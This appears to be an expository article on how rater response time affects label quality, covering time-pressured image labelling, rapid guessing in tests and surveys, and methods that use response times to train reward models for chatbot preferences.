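Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, watched streams of 100 images, each shown for 100 milliseconds, and pressed the spacebar whenever they saw a dog. They usually pressed it while the third image after the dog was showing, and for some dogs they didn't press it at all. After each press, the screen displayed the last four images so that workers could see that the system allowed for their delay.

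To join, workers had to pass a test with 25 target images in a stream of 200. They had to react to at least 60 percent of the targets, and at least 90 percent of their keypresses had to come within half a second of a target. The researchers also included a few images whose labels they already knew in the paid streams, to help measure each worker's speed and catch anyone who never reacted.

In a separate calibration study, 1,000 workers watched polka-dot patterns and pressed the key for one of two colors. They reacted after 378 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 92 milliseconds. Because a keypress could be traced to a handful of images but not to a single one, Krishna and colleagues showed the same images to several workers, each in a different random order.

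### Tracing a late keypress back to its image

The method gives each image a weight that depends on how long before a keypress it appeared. If the gap was $d$ milliseconds, the weight is proportional to

$$w(d) = e^{-(d-378)^2/(2 \times 92^2)}$$

This is the bell curve of delays, scaled so that an image shown exactly 378 milliseconds before the keypress gets a weight of 1.

Suppose two workers see the same images in different orders, and only one image shows a dog. Worker 1 is slow and presses the key 480 milliseconds after the dog appears, while Worker 2 is fast and presses it after 280 milliseconds. In each case, another image appeared 380 milliseconds before the keypress.

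| Image | Worker 1: gap | Weight | Worker 2: gap | Weight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 480 ms | 0.54 | 280 ms | 0.57 | 1.11 |
| Sofa | 380 ms | 1.00 | Far from the keypress | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Bicycle | Far from the keypress | 0.00 | 380 ms | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Worker 1's keypress points to the sofa and worker 2's to the bicycle, but the dog has the highest total. The method then multiplies each total by the prior probability that the image shows a dog. If this probability is the same for every image, the ranking doesn't change. Every image that scores above a chosen threshold is labelled as a dog. With a higher threshold, the method wrongly labels fewer images as dogs but misses more real ones.

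Because the two workers' weights are added, one worker's keypresses still count if the other misses the dog. Multiplying the weights is the more usual way to combine independent evidence, but a single miss would then reduce the dog's score to almost nothing unless the model also allowed for misses.

The shuffling matters too. If both workers had seen the images in worker 1's order and reacted after 480 milliseconds, the sofa would have scored 2.00 and the dog 1.08.

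### What the speed saved and what it missed

Krishna and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 images, with 500 examples of each thing that workers had to find. For each image, they compared five rushed workers with a majority vote of three workers who set their own pace. When the task is to find dogs, precision is the share of images labeled as dogs that show dogs, and recall is the share of all dog images that the method finds. The table gives the self-paced results in parentheses and includes three tasks with text. For the task of finding articles on a topic, the rushed method used two workers instead of five.

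| What workers looked for | Seconds per item | Precision | Recall | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.1 (1.5) | 99% (99%) | 94% (99%) | 9-fold |
| A person riding a motorcycle | 0.1 (1.7) | 98% (97%) | 83% (99%) | 10-fold |
| People eating breakfast | 0.1 (1.9) | 90% (93%) | 74% (89%) | 11-fold |
| Positive tweets | 0.25 (4.25) | 94% (93%) | 84% (97%) | 10-fold |
| Synonyms of a word | 0.6 (6.23) | 88% (89%) | 86% (94%) | 6-fold |
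| Articles on a topic | 2 (14.33) | 95% (96%) | 81% (94%) | 11-fold |

Across the three image tasks, both methods reached 97 percent precision. The rushed workers spent half a second per image in total, compared with 5.1 seconds for the self-paced workers. For 10,000 images, that is 83 minutes of viewing instead of 14 hours.

The tenfold saving comes with lower recall, 81 percent instead of 96. This may not matter to someone who wants 1,000 pictures of dogs and has millions of images to search. With ten rushed workers, recall rose to 96 percent and the saving fell to about fivefold, which is the fairer comparison if missed images matter. These figures also seem to count only the time images were on screen. Including a three-second countdown before each ten-second stream would reduce the tenfold saving to about eightfold. For the image tasks, the prior probabilities came from an image classifier,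 which may account for some of the precision.

The method did much worse when workers had to react to images without a dog. Recall was only 31 percent at 100 milliseconds per image. Slowing the stream to 500 milliseconds raised recall to 90 percent but reduced the saving to twofold. A dog can catch the eye at once, but workers have to search the whole image to be sure there is no dog. The signal also became too noisy when workers had to react more than once every 400 milliseconds.

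Atypical examples of their kind made up 72 percent of the images the method missed. Krishna and colleagues warn that a collection of dog pictures made this way would tend to include Labradors and leave out rare breeds such as otterhounds. Shuffling the images doesn't solve this, because an otterhound is just as hard to recognize wherever it appears in the stream.

### When hurried people make the same mistake

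Majority votes can correct errors that differ from person to person. For choices between two options, *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance* gives two conditions under which a majority vote is likely to help: people are right more than half the time on average, and they make different mistakes. If five people are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. But if haste leaves only 40 percent of people right on some item, a vote among five people is right 32 percent of the time, and a vote among 25 is right only 15 percent of the time.

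Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, tested whether votes still work when people have very little time to look. Thirty people each identified the breed of the dog in 250 photos. They were randomly assigned to see each photo for 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds, with no time limit for answering. Accuracy was 88.3, 97.8 and 96.0 percent respectively, after the researchers merged two terrier breeds that people found hard to tell apart. When the dog looked small in the photo, accuracy was 68.8 percent at 100 milliseconds and 95 percent at 1,000. The slight drop at 2,500 milliseconds may reflect boredom, since people could not answer early and four of the ten in that group complained about the wait.

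Lim and colleagues worried that haste might lead most people to the same wrong breed, an error a vote could not correct, but this rarely happened. When they sampled three people and kept only photos with a two-thirds majority, the chosen breed was right 99.6 percent of the time even at 100 milliseconds. However, only about 161 of the 250 photos had such a majority, compared with 212 at 1,000 milliseconds. If people were independently right 88 percent of the time, at least two out of three would agree on the right breed for about 240 photos, and all three would agree for about 170. Since 161 is much closer to 170, the analysis may in practice have required all three people to agree.

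The vote kept the labels accurate partly by discarding photos that people disagreed about. If a developer drops those photos permanently, the data will probably contain too few small or distant dogs. Lim and colleagues suggest showing them again with more time, which avoids this selection bias.

People do make the same mistakes as each other on other images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures in ways that pushed people who saw them for about 70 milliseconds toward a particular wrong answer. The changes mostly did not fool people who had unlimited time.

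Averaging numerical estimates has the same weakness. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) asked people to guess someone's weight from a photo. Those who had seven seconds and were told to rely on intuition were off by 39.5 pounds on average. Averaging 30 of their guesses reduced the error only to 33.5 pounds, whereas it would have fallen to about 7 if their errors had been independent. People who had unlimited time and were told to think carefully also shared most of their errors, since averaging 30 of their guesses reduced the error only from 31.6 to 27.2 pounds.

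A crowd with 15 people from each group had a much smaller error, 19.8 pounds. This suggests that a developer who has some unhurried judgments might get better results by adding rushed ones than by discarding them. But the improvement is surprisingly large for two groups looking at the same photos, and other researchers should replicate it before anyone relies on it.

### A time limit that made most people slower

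Reading a document takes longer than spotting a dog in an image, but a time limit might still help if it keeps workers from getting distracted. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) studied how well online workers judge whether a document is relevant to a search request. They found that judgments were best at 25 to 30 seconds per document, and concluded that limiting people's time improved quality.

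Maddalena's *Crowdsourcing Relevance* describes the four experiments behind this conclusion. They measured quality as agreement with earlier judgments by trained assessors, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without a time limit, majority votes of five US workers scored 0.50. Three-second limits were clearly too short.

In the last experiment, each document stayed on screen for a fixed time, and workers could not answer until it disappeared. The experiment compared many quick judgments with a few slow ones, keeping the total viewing time at 150 seconds per document. Among US workers, agreement was 0.54 with 25 people for 6 seconds each, 0.61 with five people for 30 seconds and 0.48 with three people for 50 seconds. The exact peak is uncertain, because agreement was 0.60 at 21.5 seconds but only 0.54 at 25.

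The 30-second rule made most people look for longer. When US workers judged at their own pace, half of their judgments took 13 seconds or less, and three-quarters took less than 28 seconds. In another experiment on the same documents, US workers had at most 15 or 30 seconds but could answer sooner. Their agreement was 0.49 and 0.47 respectively, no better than without a limit, although the 15-second group agreed slightly more with a second set of reference judgments. The improvement at 30 seconds may therefore have come mostly from stopping people from answering too quickly.

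Workers also did worse on technical topics, such as carbon monoxide poisoning, at most time limits. A chatbot developer shouldn't copy the 30-second figure, because people can often tell that an article is about the right subject after reading a fraction of it, but they can seldom find a mistake in its reasoning that way.

### The same corrections for chatbot answers

Krishna and colleagues could correct their workers' errors because each image had a true answer, shuffling made many of the errors independent, they could calibrate with images whose answers were known, and the delay followed a simple curve. Comparisons of chatbot answers only partly meet these conditions.

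Some chatbot comparisons have a true answer, such as which of two interest calculations is right, but developers have to choose a standard for questions of taste. *HPSv3* (2025) describes a preference dataset and a model trained on it to score AI-generated images. To set a standard, 20 professional artists judged 600 pairs of images, with a reported convergence of 80 percent. New annotators then had to match the artists' judgements on at least 16 of 20 of these pairs. This tests whether the annotators share the artists' taste, which may differ from what users of the chatbot or image generator want.

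Shuffling helps with errors that depend on position, such as a habit of clicking on the left-hand answer. If haste makes most raters favor longer answers, shuffling doesn't remove this shared bias, because an answer is the same length on either side of the screen. Closing each item after the first few raters respond could make the bias worse. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* found in a mathematical model that even modest correlations in people's information could make a majority of the earliest deciders less accurate than one person chosen at random.

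Developers can also add comparisons with known answers. *GameLabel-10K* (2024), another image dataset, included pairs in which one image came from a different prompt. A chatbot developer could similarly include an answer to a different question. Like other attention checks, these pairs show little about how a timer affects closer comparisons, so developers need a calibration sample to measure that effect.

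Response times vary much more for long texts than for a picture of a dog. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared pairs of 450-word stories at their own pace. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Reading both stories at 250 words a minute takes 216 seconds, so the fastest rater was probably skimming. Yet leaving out this rater changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower raters.

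The same person's speed can also change without a matching change in quality. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that three annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9. Their agreement stayed stable during the largest increase in speed and fell sharply only after their pace had leveled off.

Correcting for delay would not help much with chatbot comparisons, even if the delay were perfectly predictable. In the image stream, a late keypress is usually a correct answer recorded against the wrong image, so the researchers can fix it by assigning it to an earlier image. When a rater hurriedly picks the longer of two chatbot answers, the problem is poor judgment, and the researchers can't work out from the timing of the click what the rater would have noticed in the second half of the text.

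Recent experiments that assigned viewing or working times measured how haste worsens people's judgments, but did not try to recover the judgments they would have made with more time. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people saw images for 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds or without a limit, and were better at telling AI-generated images from real ones when they had more time. The task in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) is closer to rating chatbots, and people with sufficient time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information better than people with too little.

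Krishna and colleagues' method could still be useful for parts of the rating task that resemble spotting a dog in an image. Hurried raters could flag answers in the wrong language or on the wrong subject, since these faults are visible at a glance and whether an answer has them is a matter of fact. The developer could then spend the time saved on unhurried comparisons of the remaining answers.

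## Rapid guessing in tests and surveys: filtering compared with modeling

Krishna and colleagues could correct late keypresses because workers who pressed the key had usually seen a dog. But students taking a test that doesn't count toward their grades sometimes choose an option within three seconds, before they could have read the question, so they had no answer in mind for researchers to recover. Researchers in educational testing call this rapid guessing. They have compared ways of removing and modeling rapid guesses on simulated tests, where they know each student's true ability and can measure how far each method's estimates are from it.

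*Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values* (Welling, Zink and Gnambs, 2026) reports that rapid guesses make up from under 1 percent to nearly 20 percent of answers in large-scale assessments. Weaker students usually guess more often, and harder questions get more guesses. Removing guesses can therefore change the mix of students and questions in the remaining answers.

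### Setting a time threshold

*Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026) lists three situations in which people guess rapidly: time runs out on a test that matters, the test doesn't matter to them, or they see at a glance that they can't answer. Only the first involves a deadline, and people in that situation may be trying hard. Schweizer, Krampen and French (2021) describe rapid guessing as a recommended strategy for people who can't finish within a time limit. A student with thirty seconds left and six four-option questions to go will get 1.5 right on average by guessing, and none by leaving them blank.

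Response times don't always show whether people rushed because they were bored or because they were short of time. In an online reading test that Welling and colleagues analyzed, the share of answers given in under five seconds rose from 0.2 percent on the first question to 4.9 percent on the last. Either reason could explain the increase.

To find guesses, researchers usually set a threshold and count any faster answer as a guess. The simplest threshold is the same for every question, such as five seconds. Other methods set one for each question:

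- Take a fixed percentage of the average response time for that question.
- Plot the response times and look for two humps, a fast one for guesses and a slower one for real attempts. The threshold goes in the valley between them. This fails if people can solve the question so quickly that the humps merge.
- Find the time at which answers start to be right more often than chance.

Holopainen and colleagues tested five automated methods for setting response-time thresholds on simulated answers under 4,680 combinations of conditions. The most reliable method fitted two overlapping distributions to the response times and put the threshold at the lowest point between their peaks. The method based on accuracy found a threshold in 13.6 percent of the datasets that contained no guesses. This happened mostly on hard questions, where strong students answered quickly and correctly while slower, weaker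 students did worse than chance.

Even the best threshold misses many guesses. In these simulations, a real attempt typically took 1.8 seconds. When one answer in ten was a guess and guesses typically took 0.09 seconds, the best threshold missed about 13 percent of them. When guesses typically took 0.67 seconds, as they might if people glance at the question first, it missed about 56 percent. The 56 percent figure is probably too high, because the simulated guess times varied so much that a quarter of these slower guesses took longer than a typical real attempt, and Holopainen and colleagues question whether such answers count as rapid guessing.

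### Removing the student or the answer

The bluntest treatment is to remove every student who seems unmotivated. Rios, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Impact of Careless Responding on Aggregated-Scores*, compared the damage done by careless answers with that done by removing the people who gave them. Careless answers lowered the average score by about 0.20 standard deviations once they exceeded 6.25 percent of answers on an easy test, or 12.5 percent on a moderate or difficult one. Easy tests are more sensitive because guessing lowers scores more on them. A student who would get 85 percent right by trying loses 60 percentage points by guessing among four options, while one who would get 40 percent right loses only 15.

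When carelessness was related to ability, removing the unmotivated students left the average as much as 0.42 standard deviations above its true value. In the worst case, filtering caused a larger error than the one it was meant to fix. This is the same selection bias as in the cooperation experiment. Weaker students usually guess more, so removing the guessers leaves a stronger group.

Removing only the guessed answers keeps these students in the data. The effort-moderated model, which Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, introduced, gives this approach a formal basis. It treats each answer as either a real attempt or a guess. In its simplest form, the probability that student $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

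$$P_{ij} = \phi_{ij}\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}} + (1 - \phi_{ij})\,\frac{1}{h_j}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the student's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $h_j$ is the number of options. The flag $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 if the student took at least the threshold time and 0 otherwise. The first fraction has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with ability and difficulty in place of the two answers' scores. *Modeling Test-Taking Non-effort in MIRT Models* (2019) describes Wise and DeMars's version, which also lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong students from weak ones and in how often very weak students get them right.

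Suppose a student answers 20 four-option questions, all with a difficulty of zero. She tries on 16 and gets 12 right, then guesses on 4 and gets 1 right. Scoring all 20 answers alike gives 65 percent correct, which corresponds to an ability of $\ln(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62. In the effort-moderated model, a guess has a one-in-four chance of being right whatever her ability, so only the 16 real attempts affect the estimate, which rises to $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.10. The standard error grows from 0.47 to 0.58 because the estimate uses fewer answers.

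If each answer is flagged as either a guess or not a guess, modeling the guesses gives the same ability estimate as discarding just those answers. The two approaches differ only if the model can instead assign a probability that an answer was a guess.

In one study with real data and another with simulated data, Wise and DeMars found that their model fitted better than the standard one and estimated the questions' properties more accurately. Its ability estimates also agreed better with other measures of ability. *Modeling student test-taking motivation in the context of an adaptive achievement test* (2016) tested several models of unmotivated behavior against data from a real test. Only the effort-moderated model was consistent with what the students did, and it gave more accurate scores than conventional scoring.

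The model can still give wrong estimates of ability if people guess because they don't know the answer. A student might know the answers to 12 of 20 equally difficult questions, see at a glance that she doesn't know the other 8, and guess those in two seconds each. Removing the guesses leaves her with a perfect score, but they contained information about her ability because she guessed only on questions she couldn't answer. Similarly, if a rater gives up quickly on technical comparisons, a developer who removes those labels makes the rater look more competent than they are.

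### Four treatments of the same simulated test

Welling and colleagues showed how much these choices matter when comparing groups. They simulated two groups of 1,000 students taking a 20-question test under 12 combinations of conditions, with 1,000 datasets for each combination. Guesses typically took about 3.5 seconds and were right a quarter of the time, while real attempts took far longer. Within each group, stronger students tended to guess less.

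The researchers first ignored the guesses. They then adjusted for each student's overall effort, using whether the student had tried on more than 90 percent of the questions to help predict ability. The third treatment removed individual guesses, as in the effort-moderated model, and the fourth also adjusted for overall effort. The table shows the average error in the estimated gap between the groups, in standard deviations, with a separate threshold for each kind of question. A negative error means the method underestimated the gap.

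| Treatment | 5% guesses, true gap 0.5, weaker group guesses more | 15% guesses, true gap 1.0, weaker group guesses more | 15% guesses, true gap 1.0, stronger group guesses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore guesses | 0.012 | −0.069 | −0.154 |
| Adjust for overall effort | 0.013 | −0.065 | −0.148 |
| Remove individual guesses | −0.004 | 0.004 | 0.029 |
| Remove guesses and adjust for effort | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.019 |

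Adjusting for overall effort barely helped, because the guesses still counted as ordinary right and wrong answers. Removing individual guesses nearly eliminated the error, even though guessing was related to ability. When guesses were common, removing them slightly overestimated the weaker group's average, by up to 0.06 standard deviations, and the combined treatment reduced this.

The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice between the last two treatments. In the hardest condition, removing guesses gave an error of 0.029 with separate thresholds and −0.027 with a five-second threshold for every question. The five-second threshold caught at least 72 percent of guesses, compared with at least 89 percent for the separate thresholds, so it left more of the original error in place.

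When guesses are rare, the choice of treatment may make little difference. Welling and colleagues applied the same treatments when comparing reading scores by field of study among 478 current and former university students in Germany. Only about 3 percent of answers were fast enough to count as guesses. Ignoring them gave a gap of 0.66 standard deviations, while the other treatments gave gaps of 0.59 to 0.64, and each estimate had a margin of error of more than 0.2. Of the answers below the five-second threshold, 32 percent were right, compared with the 25 percent expected from pure guessing. Real attempts would explain the difference if they made up a fifth of these answers and were right 60 percent of the time.

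The effect is larger when one group guesses much more than another. Welling and colleagues cite an analysis of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in which boys guessed more than girls of the same ability. Accounting for this shifted the gender gap in favor of boys by up to 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.40 in science. A developer who compares labels from two vendors could similarly mistake a difference in effort for a difference in taste.

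### Adding each person's speed to the model

A threshold ignores the fact that some people read faster than others. The psychometrician Wim van der Linden proposed a joint model of speed and accuracy, which estimates how fast each person works as well as how able they are. It represents the time $T_{ij}$ that person $i$ takes on question $j$ as

$$\ln T_{ij} = \beta_j - \tau_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

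where $\beta_j$ is the amount of time the question demands, $\tau_i$ is the person's speed and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random variation. A second equation, like the first fraction in the effort-moderated model, gives the probability of a correct answer. The model links the two by allowing speed and ability to be correlated across people. With values from Welling and colleagues' simulation, a question with $\beta_j = 3.3$ takes a person of average speed about 27 seconds, and someone one standard deviation faster about 22.

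On its own, this model assumes that everyone is trying. Researchers can add a second distribution of response times for guesses and calculate the probability that each answer was a guess. With the same simulation values, and if one answer in ten on the test is a guess, an answer given after 8 seconds has an 85 percent chance of being a guess when the question typically takes 27 seconds, but only a 23 percent chance when it typically takes 18. A model can give such answers partial weight, whereas a threshold either keeps or drops each one. However, these models need large samples and a lot of computation, and they don't always reach a stable solution.

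Response times can also make ability estimates look more precise than they are. In *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, estimating speed and ability together increased precision by 11 to 43 percent, as much as adding roughly three to 13 questions. The increase was greatest in the models that left rapid guessing untreated. Rapid guesses are usually wrong, so they can strengthen the statistical link between speed and ability. The researchers warn that the extra precision probably comes with lower validity.

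### Surveys without right answers

Survey researchers can't check whether fast answers are correct no more often than chance, because opinion questions have no correct answer. Some careless answers also have little to do with speed. According to *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a review from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, 5 to 15 percent of survey responses may show notable carelessness, and many more people may be careless for only part of a survey. If researchers keep or remove each respondent as a whole, they will either retain this second group's careless answers or lose its good ones.

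Careless answers can distort the relationships between factors in ways other than making them look weaker. *Media consumption and self-perceived multilingual identity in short-video vlog-assisted informal digital language* describes a survey of 675 people, of whom 27 gave the same answer to all 61 questions, either all 1s or all 7s. The researchers removed these people and found that keeping them would have materially distorted the results about how factors interact.

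A small share of respondents can make unrelated questions appear correlated. Suppose two unrelated questions each have an average answer of 4 on the seven-point scale and a standard deviation of 1.5. If 4 percent of respondents instead answer both questions with a 1 or both with a 7, in equal numbers, the correlation between the questions will be about 0.14. The same could happen if chatbot raters score accuracy, style and advice separately but a few give every answer the top or bottom score on all three. The developer might then conclude that more accurate answers also tend to have better style.

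The researchers identified these respondents by their identical answers rather than their speed. This rule would catch a distracted person who slowly gave 61 identical answers, but would miss someone who clicked quickly at random. A speed rule would catch the second person and miss the first, and it could also remove people who simply read fast.

### One cutoff for every item

People who build datasets for search engines often remove fast judgments too. For *TripJudge*, Althammer, Hofstätter and colleagues (2022) had 135 computer science students judge how relevant medical documents were to search requests. They removed judgments made in less than one second and ended up with 38,810, which took an average of 48 seconds each. Nobody can read a few sentences in one second, so the rule probably removed almost no real attempts, but it would also have kept any judgment made after three seconds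 of skimming.

Students took 39 seconds on average to judge a document "Wrong," 44 for "Perfect" and 54 for "Partial." If the spread of times was similar for each verdict, raising the cutoff would have removed more of the clear cases ("Wrong" and "Perfect") and left a larger share of borderline ones ("Partial").

Qarout, Checco and Demartini (2016), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments*, recorded how long 120 online workers took to judge 30 documents each. All workers who finished in under 500 seconds, about 17 seconds per document, were less than 80 percent accurate. But most of those who took between 500 and 1,800 seconds were anywhere from 60 to 100 percent accurate. Qarout and colleagues concluded that a minimum time can filter out people who judge at random, but that time alone isn't enough to judge quality.

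The relationship between time and quality also differs from item to item. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, analyzed a task in which workers decided whether a web address matched a name from a news article. They examined 13 correct matches that had more than ten judgments each. Slower workers were significantly more accurate on three of these and significantly less accurate on two, and the other eight showed no clear relationship. The samples are small, but five significant results out of 13 is more than the one or so that chance alone would produce.

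Part of the reason is that some names are ambiguous. For "Southern Avenue," a worker might have to open the page to see whether it was about the right thing, while for "Switzerland" the web address was enough. In one group of Indian workers, the most precise judgments about Switzerland took between 5 and 20 seconds, but across all items the group's judgments were better when they took more than 80 seconds. An 80-second minimum based on the overall pattern would have discarded the group's most precise judgments about Switzerland.

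Venanzi and colleagues built a model that learns a separate time window for each item, how often each worker makes a real attempt, and which mistakes each worker tends to make. The table compares it with simpler versions of itself. The name-matching score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct match above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. For the second task, judging the sentiment of tweets about the weather, the score is the share of tweets in each category that the model labeled correctly, averaged over the five categories.

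| Version of the model | Names, US workers | Names, Indian workers | Weather tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker accuracy only | 0.642 | 0.541 | 0.705 |
| Plus each worker's effort | 0.774 | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Plus time windows for each item | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.730 |

For the US workers, most of the improvement came from estimating which workers were trying, and the time windows added very little. The time windows helped more with the Indian workers, whose judgments were less accurate to begin with. On the tweets, a simple majority vote scored 0.727, almost as high as the full model. The full model also had no consistent advantage when there were few judgments to learn from.

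That is a problem for preference data, where a pair of answers may have only a few labels. A school test can collect hundreds of response times for one question, enough to look for a valley between guesses and real attempts, but three labels on one pair of chatbot answers are too few. A single cutoff for all pairs doesn't need many labels per pair, but it works poorly when some questions take much longer than others. A ten-second cutoff, which drops the Canberra label, would keep the label of someone who spent 40 seconds on the two student-loan answers, which take more than three minutes to read. A five-second cutoff would keep the Canberra label but still miss the skimmer, and a two-minute cutoff would catch the skimmer but remove nearly every label on easy questions.

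It would be better to scale the cutoff to the length of the text, which is known before anyone answers, but this would still misclassify some careful judgments. For example, if one of two 400-word answers is in the wrong language, an attentive rater can choose the other within seconds. To check for this, a developer could ask several raters to judge a sample of the quickly labeled items again without a time limit, and see whether they agree with the original choices more often on some kinds of items than on others.

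## Reward learning from choices and response times

Filters for careless work flag very fast answers as suspect, but several recent methods for training reward models, including *ResponseRank*, use them as evidence of a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, strong preferences make decisions faster, but so does a deadline that brings the boundaries closer together. These methods can therefore overestimate the strength of preferences given under time pressure.

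Response times help measure strong preferences because choices alone reveal little about how strong they are. If two pairs of answers have score differences of 6 and 8, raters would choose the worse answer about 25 times in 10,000 on the first pair and 3 times in 10,000 on the second. A developer would need roughly 5,000 labels on each pair to tell them apart reliably from choices alone. With boundaries at 1.5, the average decision times are 0.75 and 0.56 seconds, and about 60 timed labels on each pair would be enough.

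### Dividing the average choice by the average time

Let $c$ be +1 if the rater chooses answer A and −1 if the rater chooses B. Let $t$ be the decision time, which leaves out the time spent reading before the rater starts to weigh the answers. Suppose the rater has no initial leaning, so the total evidence starts at zero. It ends at $+a$ if the rater chooses A and at $-a$ otherwise, so its average final position is $a\,\mathbb{E}[c]$. The total also moves by $v$ per second on average, which makes its average final position $v\,\mathbb{E}[t]$. Setting these equal gives

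$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = \frac{v}{a}$$

The drift $v$ represents the difference in reward between the answers, so doubling that difference doubles the ratio. The share of raters choosing A can't keep growing in proportion to the difference, because it levels off near 100 percent.

For example, a rater with a drift of 0.6 and a boundary of 1.5 chooses A 86 percent of the time. The average choice is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72, and the average decision time is 1.79 seconds. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives 0.40, which equals 0.6/1.5. Dividing each choice by its own time before averaging would instead give 0.68, because a few very quick answers produce huge ratios.

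### A system that chooses its own questions

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this ratio to a system that has limited time to find a person's favorite option. The system shows the person pairs of options over several rounds. After each round, it estimates how much the person values each feature and drops the options that score badly. The budget is in seconds rather than questions, so slower decisions use up more of it.

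To estimate the person's preferences, the system computes the ratio for each pair and fits a linear regression across pairs. Li and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the person's true preferences divided by $a$ as the number of answers to each pair grows. They also compared how much each pair contributes to the estimate with and without response times. At a boundary of 1.5 and a drift of 2, a pair's weight is about 0.02 from choices alone. With response times, the corresponding quantity is the pair's average decision time, which is 0.75. Both numbers are 2.25 for two equally good options, so response times help mainly with strong preferences. Their guarantee is weaker than this comparison suggests, because it gives every pair the weight of the one with the shortest average time.

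In simulations built on three existing datasets, using response times made the system pick the wrong favorite less often. The paper gives the example of an online shop where people skip nearly every product. Their choices are almost all the same, but how quickly someone skips a product can indicate how little they want it.

### One label per pair

A reward-model dataset may have only one label on each pair, which leaves nothing to average. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get around this by first training two auxiliary models. One predicts the average decision time $\hat t$ for a pair, and the other makes a rough estimate $\tilde r$ of the reward difference, for instance from choices alone. With the boundary fixed at 1, they then train the final reward model, which gives a difference of $r$, to minimize the average of

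$$\left(c - (t - \hat t)\,\tilde r - r\,\hat t\right)^2$$

Without the middle term, this would be an ordinary regression of choices on $r\hat t$. If $\hat t$ were 20 percent too high, the fitted reward difference would be 17 percent too low. With the middle term and enough data, the same $\hat t$ gives a weighted average of the true difference (83 percent) and the rough estimate (17 percent). If the rough estimate is 10 percent too low, the result is only 1.7 percent too low. The two auxiliary models' errors multiply, so the result can be accurate even if neither model is. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

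Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for linear reward models, estimates from choices and response times vary less than estimates from choices alone, and that this advantage grows exponentially as preferences get stronger. For more flexible models such as neural networks, they proved that errors in the auxiliary models have only a second-order effect on the learned reward.

Their experiments used no human response times. One drew on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images, but replaced the human choices with choices and response times generated by the drift-diffusion model. An existing scoring model supplied the "true" preferences. These results show that the method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

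In a further simulation with 2,000 pairs and a boundary of 1.5, the mean squared error was 18.4 with choices alone, 12.3 with response times but no correction term, and 9.8 with the correction. The reward lost by following each model's recommendations was 0.381, 0.315 and 0.312 respectively. Nearly all the improvement in recommendations came from using response times rather than from the correction.

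*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* reaches the same ratio more simply. If $g$ is the model's estimate of $v/a$, a label with choice $c$ and response time $t$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}tg^2 - cg$ to the loss. The average loss is lowest when $g$ equals the average choice divided by the average time. This method needs no auxiliary models and never divides by a single response time. For linear preferences, the expected squared error falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels. The method also extends to some race models, in which evidence accumulates for each option and the first option to reach a threshold is chosen.

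The framework was also tested on human data. One hundred people had each made about 141 choices between money now and ten dollars later. A separate model for each person learned from the first 100 choices and predicted the rest. The models were wrong 6.3 percent of the time with response times and 7.5 percent without them, a difference of about one mistake for every two people. Using response times also raised the estimate of patience for almost 90 percent of people.

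The model was less accurate about response times. About 95 percent of them fell within one standard deviation of the predicted average. For two equally attractive options, the drift-diffusion model predicts that only about 82 percent of decision times will fall in that range, so people's times seem to have varied less than the fitted model implies.

### Raters who want different things

The methods so far assume that everyone who labels a pair has the same preference. Suppose instead that 60 percent of raters mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.6, and 40 percent strongly prefer B, with a drift of −2. At a boundary of 1.5, A gets 52 percent of the choices, although the average drift of −0.44 favors B. The simple time ratio also slightly favors A.

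*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* recovers the average drift by giving each choice a weight that depends on its decision time. At a boundary of 1.5, the weight is 2.3 for a choice made after half a second, 0.84 after one second, and 0.16 after two seconds. The paper proves that the average of the weighted choices converges to the average drift, even if each person supplies only one anonymous label. It also shows how to estimate the boundary from the fastest responses, provided everyone shares it.

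In simulations, the error kept shrinking as the data grew, while choice-only training stopped improving. The paper also reuses the data on immediate and later payments, pooling 13,793 choices from 98 people. With 5,000 labels, the estimated direction of the average preference was about 4 degrees from the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees using choices alone. The target is itself an estimate, which came from fitting each person's choices without response times.

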